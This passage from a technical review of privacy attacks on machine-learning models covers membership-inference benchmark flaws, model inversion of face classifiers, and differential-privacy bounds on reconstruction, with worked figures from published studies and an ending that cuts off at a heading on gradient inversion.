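| LAION-MI (image captions) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% | Characters that a translation program never produces |
| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% | Formatting of the preface |

The makers of some of these sets tried to remove the differences. The Gutenberg set, for instance, includes only books first published between 1850 and 1910. But the website changed the format of its prefaces between the two collection dates, and links ending in ".htm" became ".html". Even a one-month gap produces detectable differences. Papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a term tied to a computer-vision conference's March deadline.

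A blind baseline's success means that the published attacks' scores are not evidence that the attacks used information from the models, since an attack could reach the same score by detecting differences in date or format. The attacks may still have used such information.

Using a dataset's official test split does not always solve the problem. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how removing duplicates can introduce a new difference between members and non-members. Suppose a rare document appears twice in a collection. If both copies are in the training set, deduplication removes one, but if both are in the test set and researchers compare test documents only with training documents, both remain. Members and non-members then differ in how often documents repeat. *CheckMIABench* cites work in which a word-count classifier reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on sets built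 this way.

One solution is to use a model saved partway through training. The developer shuffled the training text beforehand, so the text used before that point (members) and the text used after it (non-members) come from the same distribution. In a test of this kind on Pythia, a family of open models with published training data and a known training order, blind classifiers had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505. Six published attacks that use no reference model had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 on models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. With a standard error of about 0.013, the test could miss a very small leak, but it rules out AUCs close to the 0.8 and above found with the flawed test sets.

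### Correcting for the difference

Someone auditing a finished model may have no clean split between members and non-members. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) borrows a correction from medical statistics. It treats inclusion in the training set as a drug and the attack's score as the patient's outcome. Comparing members with non-members is like a randomised trial if the developer picked the members at random. But if the members are older texts than the non-members, it is like comparing patients who chose the drug with patients who did not, and the scores may differ for reasons other than membership.

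The auditor first trains a classifier, without access to the target model, to estimate π(*x*), the probability that a text with the features of *x* is a member. Each non-member then gets the weight

*w*(*x*) = π(*x*) / (1 − π(*x*))

so that non-members that resemble members count for more. One that the classifier considers 80% likely to be a member has a weight of 4, and one at 10% has a weight of about 0.11. With *n*₁ members and an attack score *Y*, the corrected average effect of membership is

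(1/*n*₁) [ Σ_members *Y* − Σ_non-members *w*(*x*) *Y* ]

and similar weighting gives corrected versions of AUC and TPR. The same classifier that exposes a flawed test thus helps to repair it.

Even and colleagues tested the correction in a case where they knew what the result should be. They fine-tuned the smallest Pythia model on titles of White House statements from the Biden administration. A simple loss attack had an AUC above 0.95 when the non-members were titles from the second Trump administration. The correction lowered this to about 0.6, close to the attack's AUC when the non-members were other Biden titles. On a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the correction removed most of the apparent leakage for arXiv, GitHub and PubMed Central text, where members and non-members differed most.

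The method assumes that every kind of member also has some chance of appearing among the non-members. WikiMIA comes close to violating this assumption. If a classifier can almost always tell the two groups apart, the few non-members that resemble members get very large weights, and the estimate depends on a handful of texts. The correction is therefore least reliable when the groups differ most, which is also when it is most needed.

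### Matched reference models at scale

Attacks without reference models may fail on pre-trained models because the attacks are weak or because there is little membership information to find. To test this, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran LiRA with 128 reference models per attack, which required training more than 4,000 models. They drew the training sets for the target and reference models from the same pool of C4, a public collection of web pages, so the reference data matched the target's as closely as an attacker could hope for. They trained each model on its data once, with about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently.

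| Parameters | 10M | 85M | 140M | 302M | 489M | 604M | 1,018M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

The attack beats guessing at every size, so pre-trained models do leak membership. But its score never reaches 0.7 and shows no steady trend with size. The scores may also be slightly high because each training set used half of the pool, a practice that Jälkö and colleagues showed can inflate LiRA's results.

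LiRA's most confident predictions were not very reliable either. Of the 1,000 texts it scored highest for the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members, compared with half of all candidates in the test. If only 1% of candidates had been members, about 2% of texts with such high scores would have been members. Identifying a text as a member also did not make it possible to recover its content. Even the easiest of the 713 to extract would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

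Membership inference works much better when a model trains on the same texts several times. When Hayes and colleagues trained a model of the same size on only about 524,000 texts, AUC was 0.604 after one pass, 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three, and it approached 1 after 13. Fine-tuning usually resembles this case more than pre-training does, because it uses a small dataset and several passes.

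### What an attacker with public corpora can do

An attacker with only public corpora would probably do worse against a pre-trained model than Hayes and colleagues, who drew their reference text from the target's own pool. They did not measure how much a different source would weaken the attack. Web text is easy to download, so the larger obstacle may be computing power. With four reference models instead of 128, LiRA's AUC on the 140-million-parameter model fell from 0.683 to 0.594, while RMIA reached 0.643 with four. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, argue that an attack is disproportionate if it takes as much computing power as training the target. They were writing about classifiers, but by that standard, training even one full-sized reference model would make an attack on a large language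 model disproportionate.

A model fine-tuned on hospital letters is much easier to attack. The attacker needs only the candidate letter, the target's token probabilities and the public base model, and does not have to collect similar letters or train another model.

As with X-rays, the attacker needs matched data to choose a threshold. If the hospital trained only on its own letters, published case reports are certain non-members, but they differ from those letters in style and length. Length alone can cause false alarms. In one of the experiments by Ilić and colleagues, the non-members that EZ-MIA wrongly flagged as members averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all non-members. A threshold set on long case reports would probably produce too many false alarms on short discharge letters.

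## Rebuilding faces from a classifier with a different public face dataset

In membership inference the attacker already has the record, whereas in model inversion the attacker starts without it. Suppose a company trains a classifier to recognise its 1,000 employees, and an attacker gets hold of the model. The attacker knows which class belongs to a particular employee and wants a picture of that person, whom they have never seen. The attacker also has tens of thousands of public photos of other people. Research on model inversion mostly uses faces, because each class is one person, so even a "typical" image of the class shows a specific person.

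### Searching a generator for a face

Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, describe the standard version of the generator search from the first section, which dates from 2020. In the first stage, the attacker trains the generator *G* on public photos of people who are not in the private dataset. A second network, the discriminator *D*, learns to tell generated faces from real ones, and the generator improves by producing faces that the discriminator mistakes for real. In the second stage, the attacker freezes the generator and searches for the random numbers *z* that minimise

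*L*_inv(*z*) = *L*_cls(*f*(*G*(*z*)), *y*) + λ *L*_prior(*z*)

The first term is the same classification loss as before, for the target model *f* and the chosen person *y*. The prior loss *L*_prior falls as the face becomes more realistic, and λ sets the balance between the two losses. The attacker needs the target's weights to compute which small change in *z* lowers the total loss.

The generator limits what this search can find. The target's gradient, ∇*L*_cls, gives the change to every pixel that would raise its confidence fastest, but the attacker can change only *z*. If *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the pixels with respect to *z*, a step of size η changes the image by about

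−η *J* *J*ᵀ ∇*L*_cls

which keeps only the kinds of change that the generator can produce. Peng and colleagues found that the gradients are very noisy and line up with those changes only slightly better than random directions would. The generator filters out much of the noise, which helps to explain why this attack produces faces while a search over raw pixels often produces static. The filter also removes real information. If nobody in the public photos has a facial scar, the generator probably cannot draw one, however clearly the target model has learned it.

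Two later attacks use the target model in the first stage as well. In KEDMI, from *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (2020), the attacker runs every public face through the target and records the probability it gives to each of the *K* private people. The discriminator has *K* + 1 outputs, one for each person and one for fakes, and learns both to match those probabilities and to spot fakes. This encourages the generator to produce the features that the target uses to tell people apart. For each person, KEDMI then searches for the mean and spread of a distribution of *z*, which gives many faces instead of one.

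PLGMI, from *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (2023), ranks the public faces by the target classifier's confidence that they show person *y* and labels the top *n* as *y*. The attacker then trains a generator that takes one of these labels as an extra input. If *y* is a young white man with blond hair, most of the public faces labelled *y* will fit that description, so the search starts among lookalikes. This makes PLGMI powerful, but the public dataset must contain lookalikes.

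Inv-Alignment trains a network to invert the target's outputs, which is the other method from the first section. It uses no generator and does not need the target's weights.

### Swapping the public dataset

Wen and colleagues tested ten attacks, including all of these. Their main target was VGG16, a standard image network, trained on 1,000 to 20,000 photos of 1,000 people from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The attacker had another 30,000 CelebA photos.

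Wen and colleagues then replaced the attacker's data with similar but distinct datasets. They used FFHQ, which contains portraits from Flickr, in place of CelebA; CIFAR-100 in place of CIFAR-10; and Kuzushiji-MNIST, which contains handwritten Japanese characters, in place of the handwritten digits of MNIST. The generator-based attacks became moderately worse. Wen and colleagues plotted the drops without listing them, and concluded that reconstruction goes beyond filling in from auxiliary data.

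The object and digit tests measure the effect of a mismatch poorly because their "matched" data already came from five classes that the target had never seen, so the swap replaced one imperfect substitute with another. Replacing truly matched data can make reconstructions much worse. *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* (2025), which inverts a network's intermediate activations, reports this effect for MNIST digits when the auxiliary data is Kuzushiji-MNIST.

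Inv-Alignment, by contrast, apparently worked better with mismatched data. Its FID was 330.31 with CIFAR-100 as auxiliary data and 357.91 with data from the original distribution. This is weak evidence that mismatch helps, because the two figures may come from different targets. In their full results, Wen and colleagues list 357.91 as the attack's score against the face classifier trained on 20,000 images, and 345.40 as its score against the equivalent CIFAR-10 classifier. The gap of 28 is also small compared with the attack's variation on matched face data, where its FID ranged from 230 to 362 as the size of the target's training set changed, with no clear trend.

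The benchmark also puts this attack at a disadvantage. The original attack inverts the target's output on a private image. Wen and colleagues gave the inverting network randomly generated outputs instead, because they define reconstruction as starting from the model alone. Since those outputs didn't come from private photos, the network could hardly recover any such photo from them, whatever public data it had trained on.

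### Extraction or filling in

A moderate drop does not show whether the generator-based attacks get their faces from the target or just from the generator. An attack that produced plausible faces without using the target would also have a moderately worse FID after a switch from CelebA to FFHQ, since FFHQ portraits are still faces but look less like CelebA photos. Scoring random faces from each generator would show how well the attacker could do without the target, but this comparison is missing.

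Wen and colleagues' tests of defences suggest that such a comparison would matter. When they trained the face classifier on 20,000 images with differential privacy, the FID of Revealer, the basic two-stage attack, rose from 93.0 to 98.0, while KEDMI's improved slightly, from 97.7 to 94.3. Only PLGMI's became much worse, rising from 85.1 to 119.9. Either the defence did little against the first two attacks, or their FID mostly reflects how well the public faces match the private ones.

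Their backdoor experiment is a better test because it uses a feature that faces do not have. They added a black square, 16 pixels wide, to the bottom-right corner of some training images, then attacked the model. DeepInversion, which uses no auxiliary data, clearly reproduced the square, so the square must have come from the model. Revealer also reproduced it, but the paper does not specify whether Revealer's public photos contained squares. They probably did, since a generator can hardly produce a shape that is missing from its training data. In that case, the target model only had to guide the search towards the square. Inv-Alignment never produced the square, even when its auxiliary data included marked images.

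The square shows that an attack can extract something from a model, but it was the same in every marked image. Recovering one person's photo is harder. Wen and colleagues approached that question through memorisation, which they define for a photo *x* of person *y* as

mem(*x*) = Pr[*f*(*x*) = *y* | trained with *x*] − Pr[*f*(*x*) = *y* | trained without *x*]

and average over 1,000 training photos. They also took 1,000 original photos and, for each, one reconstruction from a model of every training size. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked the reconstruction that looked most like the original, in five repeated votes. The results for PLGMI were:

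| Training images | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images per person | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Memorisation | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.862 | 0.539 | 0.386 | 0.301 |
| FID (lower is better) | 127.7 | 107.9 | 104.8 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 85.1 |
| PSNR (higher is better) | 9.4 | 10.2 | 10.6 | 10.9 | 11.3 | 11.5 |
| Originals for which GPT-4o preferred this size | 325 | 133 | 162 | 192 | 120 | 68 |

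By FID and PSNR, the attack improved as the training set grew. By likeness to individual originals, it did best on the smallest set and worst on the largest. (Random choices would give each size about 167 wins.)

Both standard measures tend to improve with more images, even when the reconstructions are no better. FID tends to be lower, which counts as better, for larger samples. The PSNR here compares each reconstruction with the nearest original of the same person, and the nearest of twenty photos will usually be closer than a single photo.

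The fall in likeness fits the idea that models leak what they memorise, but the number of images per person changed at the same time. With one photo per person, a model trained without that photo has never seen the person, so memorisation is close to 1 almost by definition. The attack is also designed to produce a typical picture of the person, which is the photo itself when there is only one and some blend when there are twenty. Likeness to any particular photo would then fall even if the model stored just as much about each one. The vote also favours the attack, because Wen and colleagues chose the candidates by their PSNR against the originals, which a real attacker doesn't have.

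Two of their other experiments are cleaner because they changed only the target model and kept the same private photos. In the first, they narrowed the target's last feature layer from 2,048 numbers to 512 or 128 so that it could store less. GPT-4o preferred the full-width model's reconstructions for 917 of the 1,000 originals with the smallest training set and for 742 with the largest. It preferred the narrowest model's for fewer than ten in each case. In the second, they compared a target trained from scratch with one pre-trained on other data and then fine-tuned on the private photos. GPT-4o preferred the fine-tuned model's reconstructions for between 983 and 997 of the 1,000 originals at every training set size.

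The target clearly contributes something to the reconstructions, since changing it in these ways would make no difference if the faces came only from the public data. Some of the preference may still be for sharper images, because the reconstructions from fine-tuned models were also less blurred. The second result contrasts with the finding by Jebreel and colleagues that starting from a pre-trained network made membership inference much harder. Both results can hold, because a model may reveal more about what a person looks like while revealing less about which photos it was trained on.

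### Convincing faces of the wrong person

Votes of this kind rank reconstructions against each other but don't show whether any of them is recognisable. Most papers instead report attack accuracy, the share of reconstructions that a second classifier, trained on the same private photos, assigns to the right person. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) shows that many reconstructions counted as successes this way look like someone else.

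Part of the problem is that the evaluator must pick from a fixed list of people, 530 or 1,000 in these tests, and has no "none of them" option. A face with the right age, sex and hair colour may be closer to the intended person than to anyone else on the list. It then counts as a success, although nobody who knew the person would recognise it.

The search can also find images that score highly for reasons no human would notice. A Type I adversarial example is an image that looks clearly different from the original but gets the same label from a model. An attack that maximises the target's confidence can easily produce one, and the evaluator often gives it the same wrong label because it was trained on the same task with the same photos.

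Ho and colleagues took PLGMI reconstructions that had failed a separate identity check and ran them through the standard evaluator, which assigned 97.55% of them to the intended person. When they paired real photos of strangers with randomly chosen identities, the evaluator assigned 0.00% of the photos to those identities. Ho and colleagues interpreted the gap as a sign of adversarial features. Random strangers are a weak control, though, because a failed reconstruction may still broadly resemble the intended person. Photos of real lookalikes would show how much of the gap comes from resemblance.

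The identity check uses Google's Gemini 2.0 model to compare the reconstruction with four real photos of the person and decide whether they show the same individual. It is also too lenient. On reconstructions that people had already judged, it accepted 95% of the good ones and 23% of the bad ones.

### What a different face dataset costs the attacker

Most inversion experiments take their private and public faces from the same dataset. *PPO-MI* (2025), for example, splits CelebA into 9,177 public and 1,000 private people, and FaceScrub, another celebrity dataset, into 330 public and 200 private. Nobody appears in both sets, so the attacker never has a photo of the person they are looking for. But both sets contain celebrities photographed in similar settings, and the images are prepared in the same way, so the distribution match is close to ideal, as it is with the random splits in membership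 inference.

Ho and colleagues' tests include several pairs in which only the public dataset differs. LOMMA adds extra models to keep the search from overfitting to the target, and IF-GMI also searches the generator's intermediate layers. The first three attacks target VGG16 and IF-GMI targets ResNet-18, both standard networks.

| Attack | Private faces | Public faces | Standard accuracy | Identity check |
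|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLGMI | CelebA | CelebA | 98.73% | 73.73% |
| PLGMI | CelebA | FFHQ | 88.67% | 48.47% |
| LOMMA | CelebA | CelebA | 90.13% | 79.93% |
| LOMMA | CelebA | FFHQ | 63.07% | 55.27% |
| KEDMI | CelebA | CelebA | 73.13% | 69.53% |
| KEDMI | CelebA | FFHQ | 42.47% | 38.07% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 95.85% | 34.46% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | MetFaces | 72.50% | 1.56% |

By the identity check, the three attacks lost between 31% and 45% of their successes when the public faces came from FFHQ instead of CelebA. A shortage of data probably isn't the reason, since FFHQ has 70,000 images, compared with the 30,000 public photos from CelebA. PLGMI lost only 10% of its successes by the standard measure, but 34% by the identity check. The standard measure's evaluator, which was trained on CelebA photos, also wrongly rejected 11% of PLGMI's good reconstructions when the public faces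 came from FFHQ, compared with 1.5% when they came from CelebA.

The two measures can differ widely. With MetFaces, a set of 1,336 faces from works of art, IF-GMI still reached 72.50% by the standard measure, but fewer than 2% of the faces it rebuilt passed the identity check. MetFaces is both tiny and badly matched, so the result does not separate the effect of size from that of poor match.

These figures also suggest that the attacks extract information about the private people. None of those people appears in the public photos, and PLGMI's 48% with FFHQ is well above the 8% rate at which Gemini wrongly matched real photos of different CelebA people. If Gemini accepted 23% of the failed reconstructions here too, the true success rate would be about 35%, which is still hard to explain as filling in from the public photos. (The error rate must vary between tests, since the MetFaces score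 is below 2%.) Most likely, the target supplies the person's distinguishing features and the public dataset supplies the rest of a realistic photograph. Because the targets were trained on about 27 images of each person, the attack recovers the person's general appearance rather than a particular photo. The same success against a diagnostic model would not identify anyone, because thousands of patients share each class.

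*DiffMI* (2025) reports that a close match brought little practical benefit. Its generator was trained on CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA, but the attack did not do much better on people from that dataset than on people from another one. However, *DiffMI* attacks face-recognition models, which turn each photo into a long list of numbers describing the face. The list carries far more detail than a class label, so the attacker probably has less to fill in from public faces.

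A poor result with a different public face dataset may also come from a badly tuned search. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, kept the generator and target fixed and changed only the loss function and learning rate. Standard accuracy rose from 82.3% to 96.9% on an undefended FaceScrub model, and from 10.5% to 69.2% on a model defended with negative label smoothing.

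They also show that the standard evaluator can miss successes. For a target trained to resist adversarial examples, that evaluator matched 43.0% of the reconstructions to the right person, while an evaluator trained in a similar way matched 90.1% of the same images. Both evaluators choose from a fixed list of people, so either may accept a stranger's face as the right person's. But the gains from tuning suggest that the losses in the table are not inevitable with FFHQ. Ho and colleagues kept each attack's original settings, and an attacker who retuned the search for the new generator might recover some of the lost accuracy.

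## How much the attacker's prior knowledge reveals on its own

Public data alone can bring an attacker close to a private image, so to measure how much more the model reveals, researchers have to specify what the attacker already knew. Two papers on reconstruction make very different assumptions about this prior knowledge.

### An attacker who knows every record but one

*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) studies an attacker who knows every training record except one and wants to recover the missing one. This informed attacker also has the model's weights and knows how the owner trained it. Few real outsiders would know this much, but a defence that stops this attacker also stops anyone who knows less.

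For simple models such as logistic regression, an attacker who knows every training record but one can reconstruct the missing record exactly. This works when training has fully converged, because the gradients of all the training records then sum to zero. The attacker can compute the gradients of the known records, use them to find the missing record's gradient, and solve for its contents. The attack requires no auxiliary data and works whether or not the model overfits.

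Neural networks are harder to invert, so the attacker uses auxiliary images:

1. The attacker adds one auxiliary image to the known records and trains a shadow model on them, then repeats this with thousands of other images.
2. The attacker trains a second network, the reconstructor, to take a shadow model's weights and output the image that was added.
3. The attacker feeds the target's weights to the reconstructor, which outputs a guess at the missing image.

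Balle and colleagues compared each reconstruction with the closest image the attacker already had. On MNIST digits, the reconstructions had an average MSE of 0.0089, against 0.0232 for the closest existing image. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.0049 and 0.0291. A reconstruction with a lower error than the closest existing image must contain information from the model.

The attack worked about as well with auxiliary images from CIFAR-100 as with images from CIFAR-10, but it needed about 8,000 shadow models to beat the baseline on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. It also needed the target model's exact initial weights. Without them, the MSE rose to 0.0695 on MNIST and 0.0931 on CIFAR-10, much worse than the baseline. An attacker might know these weights if the owner fine-tuned a public model.

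### An attacker who knows only the distribution

In *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, Maciazek and Allison (2025) drop the assumption that the attacker already knows some of the training records. Their attacker has the model's weights and knows the training method, the size of the training set and the distribution of the records. In practice, knowing the distribution means having a large collection of similar images. The model's owner has taken a pre-trained network, replaced its last layer or two, and trained only the new part on 10 to 40 private images.

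The attacker again trains a reconstructor on the weights of shadow models, but now trains each shadow model on its own random set of auxiliary images. Maciazek and Allison used 2.56 million shadow models per experiment, which is feasible because only a small part of each network is trained, on a few images.

This attack succeeds if its output is close to any of the *N* training images, which makes lucky guesses more likely. If a fixed guess has a chance κ of being close enough to one random image, its chance of matching at least one of *N* is

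1 − (1 − κ)^*N*

If a guess based only on prior knowledge has a 5% chance (κ) of matching any one training image, it has a 40% chance of matching at least one of 10 images and an 87% chance of matching at least one of 40. Maciazek and Allison therefore also measured how often a reconstruction matched an image from an unrelated training set of the same size, which they call the false-positive rate. When they set the tolerance for a 1% false-positive rate, the attack on models trained with 10 images succeeded 43.1% of the time on MNIST, 21.7% on CIFAR-10 and 38.5% on CelebA faces. With 40 training images, success fell to between 4% and 5%.

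Unlike the informed attacker, this attacker did not need the exact starting weights, although large random starting values weakened the attack. A close match between the auxiliary data and the training data mattered more for this attacker than for the informed one. With a looser tolerance, the attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 38.8% of the time with a false-positive rate of 6.3%. When the auxiliary images came from CIFAR-100 with random labels, these rates fell to 17.1% and 4.4%. The informed attacker can probably tolerate a poor match because the known records already reveal most of how the target's weights came about.

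### The best guess without the model

Balle and colleagues also define a measure of protection that takes the attacker's prior into account, called reconstruction robustness. The prior π gives the probability of each possible value of the missing record *Z*. The error function ℓ measures how far a reconstruction is from the original, and the tolerance η is the largest error that still counts as success. A training algorithm is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if, for every set of known records and every attack *R*,

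Pr[ ℓ(*Z*, *R*(θ)) ≤ η ] ≤ γ

where *Z* is a random draw from π and θ is the model trained on the known records and *Z*. The baseline is the best chance of success for someone who ignores the model and always guesses the same record *z*₀:

κ = max over *z*₀ of Pr[ ℓ(*Z*, *z*₀) ≤ η ]

If the algorithm satisfies pure differential privacy for swapping one record for another, then no attack can succeed with probability above

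κ · *e*^ε

Suppose the hospital had trained on another patient's record instead of *Z*, drawn independently from the same prior. The model would contain no information about *Z*, so no attack could succeed with probability above κ. Training on *Z* instead makes each possible model at most *e*^ε times as likely, so the chance of success can rise by at most the same factor.

This bound can exceed 100%, in which case it is no help. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, give a tighter one:

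*e*^ε / (*e*^ε − 1 + 1/κ)

Differential privacy limits how much an attacker gains over prior knowledge alone, multiplying the odds of a correct guess by at most *e*^ε. If the attacker's prior chance of guessing correctly, κ, is 1%, the odds are 1 to 99. With ε at 5, they rise to at most 148 to 99, a probability of about 60%.

| Baseline κ | ε | κ · *e*^ε | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
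| 20% | 1 | 54% | 40% |
| 50% | 1 | Over 100% | 73% |
| 1% | 5 | Over 100% | 60% |

The row with κ at 50% corresponds to membership inference starting from even odds. The same ε that allows 73% accuracy there may allow almost no reconstruction, because an attacker recovering a whole image usually starts from a far lower baseline.

The baseline can be very low for records made up of many numbers. Suppose the attacker knows only that a record is in a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions. The chance of guessing a point within 0.5 of it is at most 0.5^100, so even with an ε of 50, the chance of reconstruction stays below about 4 in a billion. Balle and colleagues offer this as one explanation for why their attack failed even at large values of ε. The argument is weaker for a hospital's X-rays because an attacker can learn from public X-rays which combinations of pixels are plausible, which raises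 the baseline κ.

### The guarantee and the chance of success

Differential privacy's guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows. *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024) explains that it does not depend on the attacker's computing power or other datasets. But the absolute chance of reconstruction also depends on the attacker's prior knowledge.

Suppose an attacker replaces a collection of mixed medical images with X-rays from a very similar hospital, and κ, the success rate without the model, rises from 1% to 20%. With ε at 1, the highest possible success rate with the model rises from 2.7% to 40%, although the model and its guarantee are unchanged. The attacker could achieve half of that 40% without the model. Better auxiliary data therefore raises both the baseline and the attack's success, and only success above the baseline is evidence of a leak.

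Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, divide an attack's root-mean-square error by that of the best guess from the prior alone, which is the average image. A ratio of 1 means that the attack does no better than this guess. They also derive a minimum average ratio for any attack on a model trained with DP-SGD, the standard method for differentially private training, which limits each record's gradient and adds random noise. This minimum holds even for an attacker who knows the data distribution and every other training record.

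The minimum depends on how many bits of information training reveals about the record and how varied the records are. In the simplest case, where a record is *m* independent values from the same bell curve and training reveals *b* bits about it, the ratio is at least 2^(−*b*/*m*). For a record of 1,000 values, 100 bits would leave at least 93% of the error, and 1,000 bits at least 50%. Pixels in real images are correlated, so the minimum is usually lower. On four image datasets, it still ruled out perfect reconstruction for some values of ε above 10. The minimum applies to the average error over records, so an attack might do better on particular ones.

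### Subtracting what the attacker could guess anyway

Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Disclosure Risk in Differential Privacy* that reconstruction robustness can be misleading because it counts correct guesses as leaks. They demonstrated this with an attack that never uses the target model and instead trains a classifier on 49,000 public records to predict a sensitive attribute from a person's other attributes. The attack scored 0.81 for race in census data and 0.73 for ethnicity in Texas hospital records. These scores would suggest a serious leak from the target model if read as a measure of risk.

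Their replacement, reconstruction advantage, compares the same attack on two models:

advantage = Pr[success on *Z*₁ | model trained with *Z*₁] − Pr[success on *Z*₁ | model trained with *Z*₀ instead]

Here *Z*₀ and *Z*₁ are independent draws from the prior. The subtraction removes what the attacker already knew and what any model trained on similar people would reveal. The attack on the census and Texas data has an advantage of 0. Maciazek and Allison's false-positive rate serves a similar purpose, since it also measures success against the wrong training set.

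Under pure differential privacy, the advantage is at most

(*e*^ε − 1) / (*e*^ε + 1) × (1 − *c*)

where *c* is the chance that two random draws are the same record. If *c* is negligible, the limit is 46 percentage points when ε is 1 and almost 99 when ε is 5. It applies even if the attacker knows part or all of the target record, so it is loose for attackers who know less. For an attacker who knows nothing specific about the target and has a baseline of 1%, a tighter version limits the advantage to 1.7 points when ε is 1.

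Guerra-Balboa and colleagues also report that attacks on MNIST models broke the published bounds on reconstruction robustness when the attacker knew which digit the missing image showed. This is weaker evidence against the bounds than it appears, because they were calculated with a prior that ignored the digit. If the attacker knows that the image is a 7, the prior should cover only 7s, which gives a higher κ. Swanberg and colleagues handle known attributes this way. The objection about guesswork is stronger, but reporting κ next to the success rate largely answers it.

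An attacker with a low advantage can still know a lot. The Texas attack correctly infers many patients' ethnicity, but leaving a patient's record out of the training data would not have prevented the inference.

### Planning for the worst case or a realistic attacker

A hospital that uses a small ε to stop the informed attacker gets a less accurate model. In *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026), the AUC of a classifier pre-trained on ImageNet fell from 0.888 to 0.745 when ε was 1. Public medical data can help the defender as well as the attacker, because pre-training on it can reduce this loss. With pre-training on MIMIC, which is closer to the task, AUC fell from 0.900 to 0.839 at an ε of 0.7.

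Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, argue that hospitals should plan for a more realistic attacker. They compare three:

- The worst-case attacker already has the target image and can manipulate training.
- The relaxed attacker does not have the image, but has a method that either reconstructs it perfectly or fails, and only has to decide which has happened.
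- The realistic attacker can alter the model and its training settings but has no access to the training data.

They calculated upper limits on the risk for the worst-case and relaxed attackers, and ran an actual attack for the realistic one. They counted an image as reconstructed if the SSIM was above 0.8. In the table, performance is a correlation between predicted and true diagnoses for the skin lesions, and the overlap between predicted and true liver outlines for the CT scans.

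| Dataset | ε | Performance | Worst-case risk | Relaxed risk | Realistic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 1 | 15.6% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Skin lesions | 20 | 42.8% | 22.3% | 0.78% | 0% |
| Skin lesions | 10⁹ | 52.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Skin lesions | No privacy | 51.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Liver scans | 1 | 42.8% | 1.66% | 0.97% | 0% |
| Liver scans | 20 | 79.1% | 74.2% | 27.4% | 0% |
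| Liver scans | 10⁹ | 91.2% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Liver scans | No privacy | 91.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With ε at a billion, the noise stopped the realistic attack with almost no loss in performance. Ziller and colleagues conclude that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent. They argue that someone who already had the images would have little reason to attack the model, and that patients probably worry more about reconstruction than about membership. They accept that a hospital that must hide membership still needs a much smaller ε.

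The case for worst-case planning comes mostly from outside medical imaging. Swanberg and colleagues point out that a mathematical bound, unlike a failed attack, rules out a better attack later. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) argues that formal guarantees are attractive mainly because they make empirical checks unnecessary, and that a large ε loses this advantage. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) repeats a warning from the developers of differential privacy that a large ε can permit "a form of privacy theatre".

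The 0% figures apply to one attack with a very weak prior. An earlier version of the medical study, *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (2023), describes a realistic attacker who might know the dimensions of the images but nothing about their contents. An attacker who has downloaded a public medical dataset knows more than that.

Maciazek and Allison's attacker has a much stronger prior, and stopping it took far more noise. For models trained on 10 images, bringing the attack close to guessing required an ε of about 7 on MNIST and 16 on CIFAR-10, which reduced accuracy by more than 30 percentage points. With 40 images, the drop was just over 10 points. These training sets are much smaller than most medical ones, and a larger set can be easier to protect. With 10,000 digits in the training set, Balle and colleagues stopped even the informed attacker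 with a large ε and a negligible loss of accuracy. Still, the results for small sets are a reason not to assume that an ε of a billion would stop an attacker who has similar images.

*Generalised Likelihood Ratio Testing Adversaries through the Differential Privacy Lens* (2022) derives guarantees against a slightly weaker attacker and recommends reporting them only alongside the worst-case guarantees. A hospital following this recommendation for the liver model with ε at 20 would report risks of 74%, 27% and 0% together, and would need to add that the 0% comes from an attack that used no similar scans.

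## Recovering inputs from gradients and activations: how much auxiliary data is enough

A hospital that trains a model jointly with others exposes signals much more specific than the finished model, which combines information from thousands of patients. Each gradient reflects only the X-rays in one batch, and each activation in split learning comes from a single X-ray. If most of an image survives in the signal, the attacker may need public X-rays only to learn how to decode the signal. A malicious server may not need any, because it can alter the model so that a simple formula recovers the images. An honest-but-curious attacker has to work with the signals the agreed model produces.

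### Searching for the input or training a network to decode it

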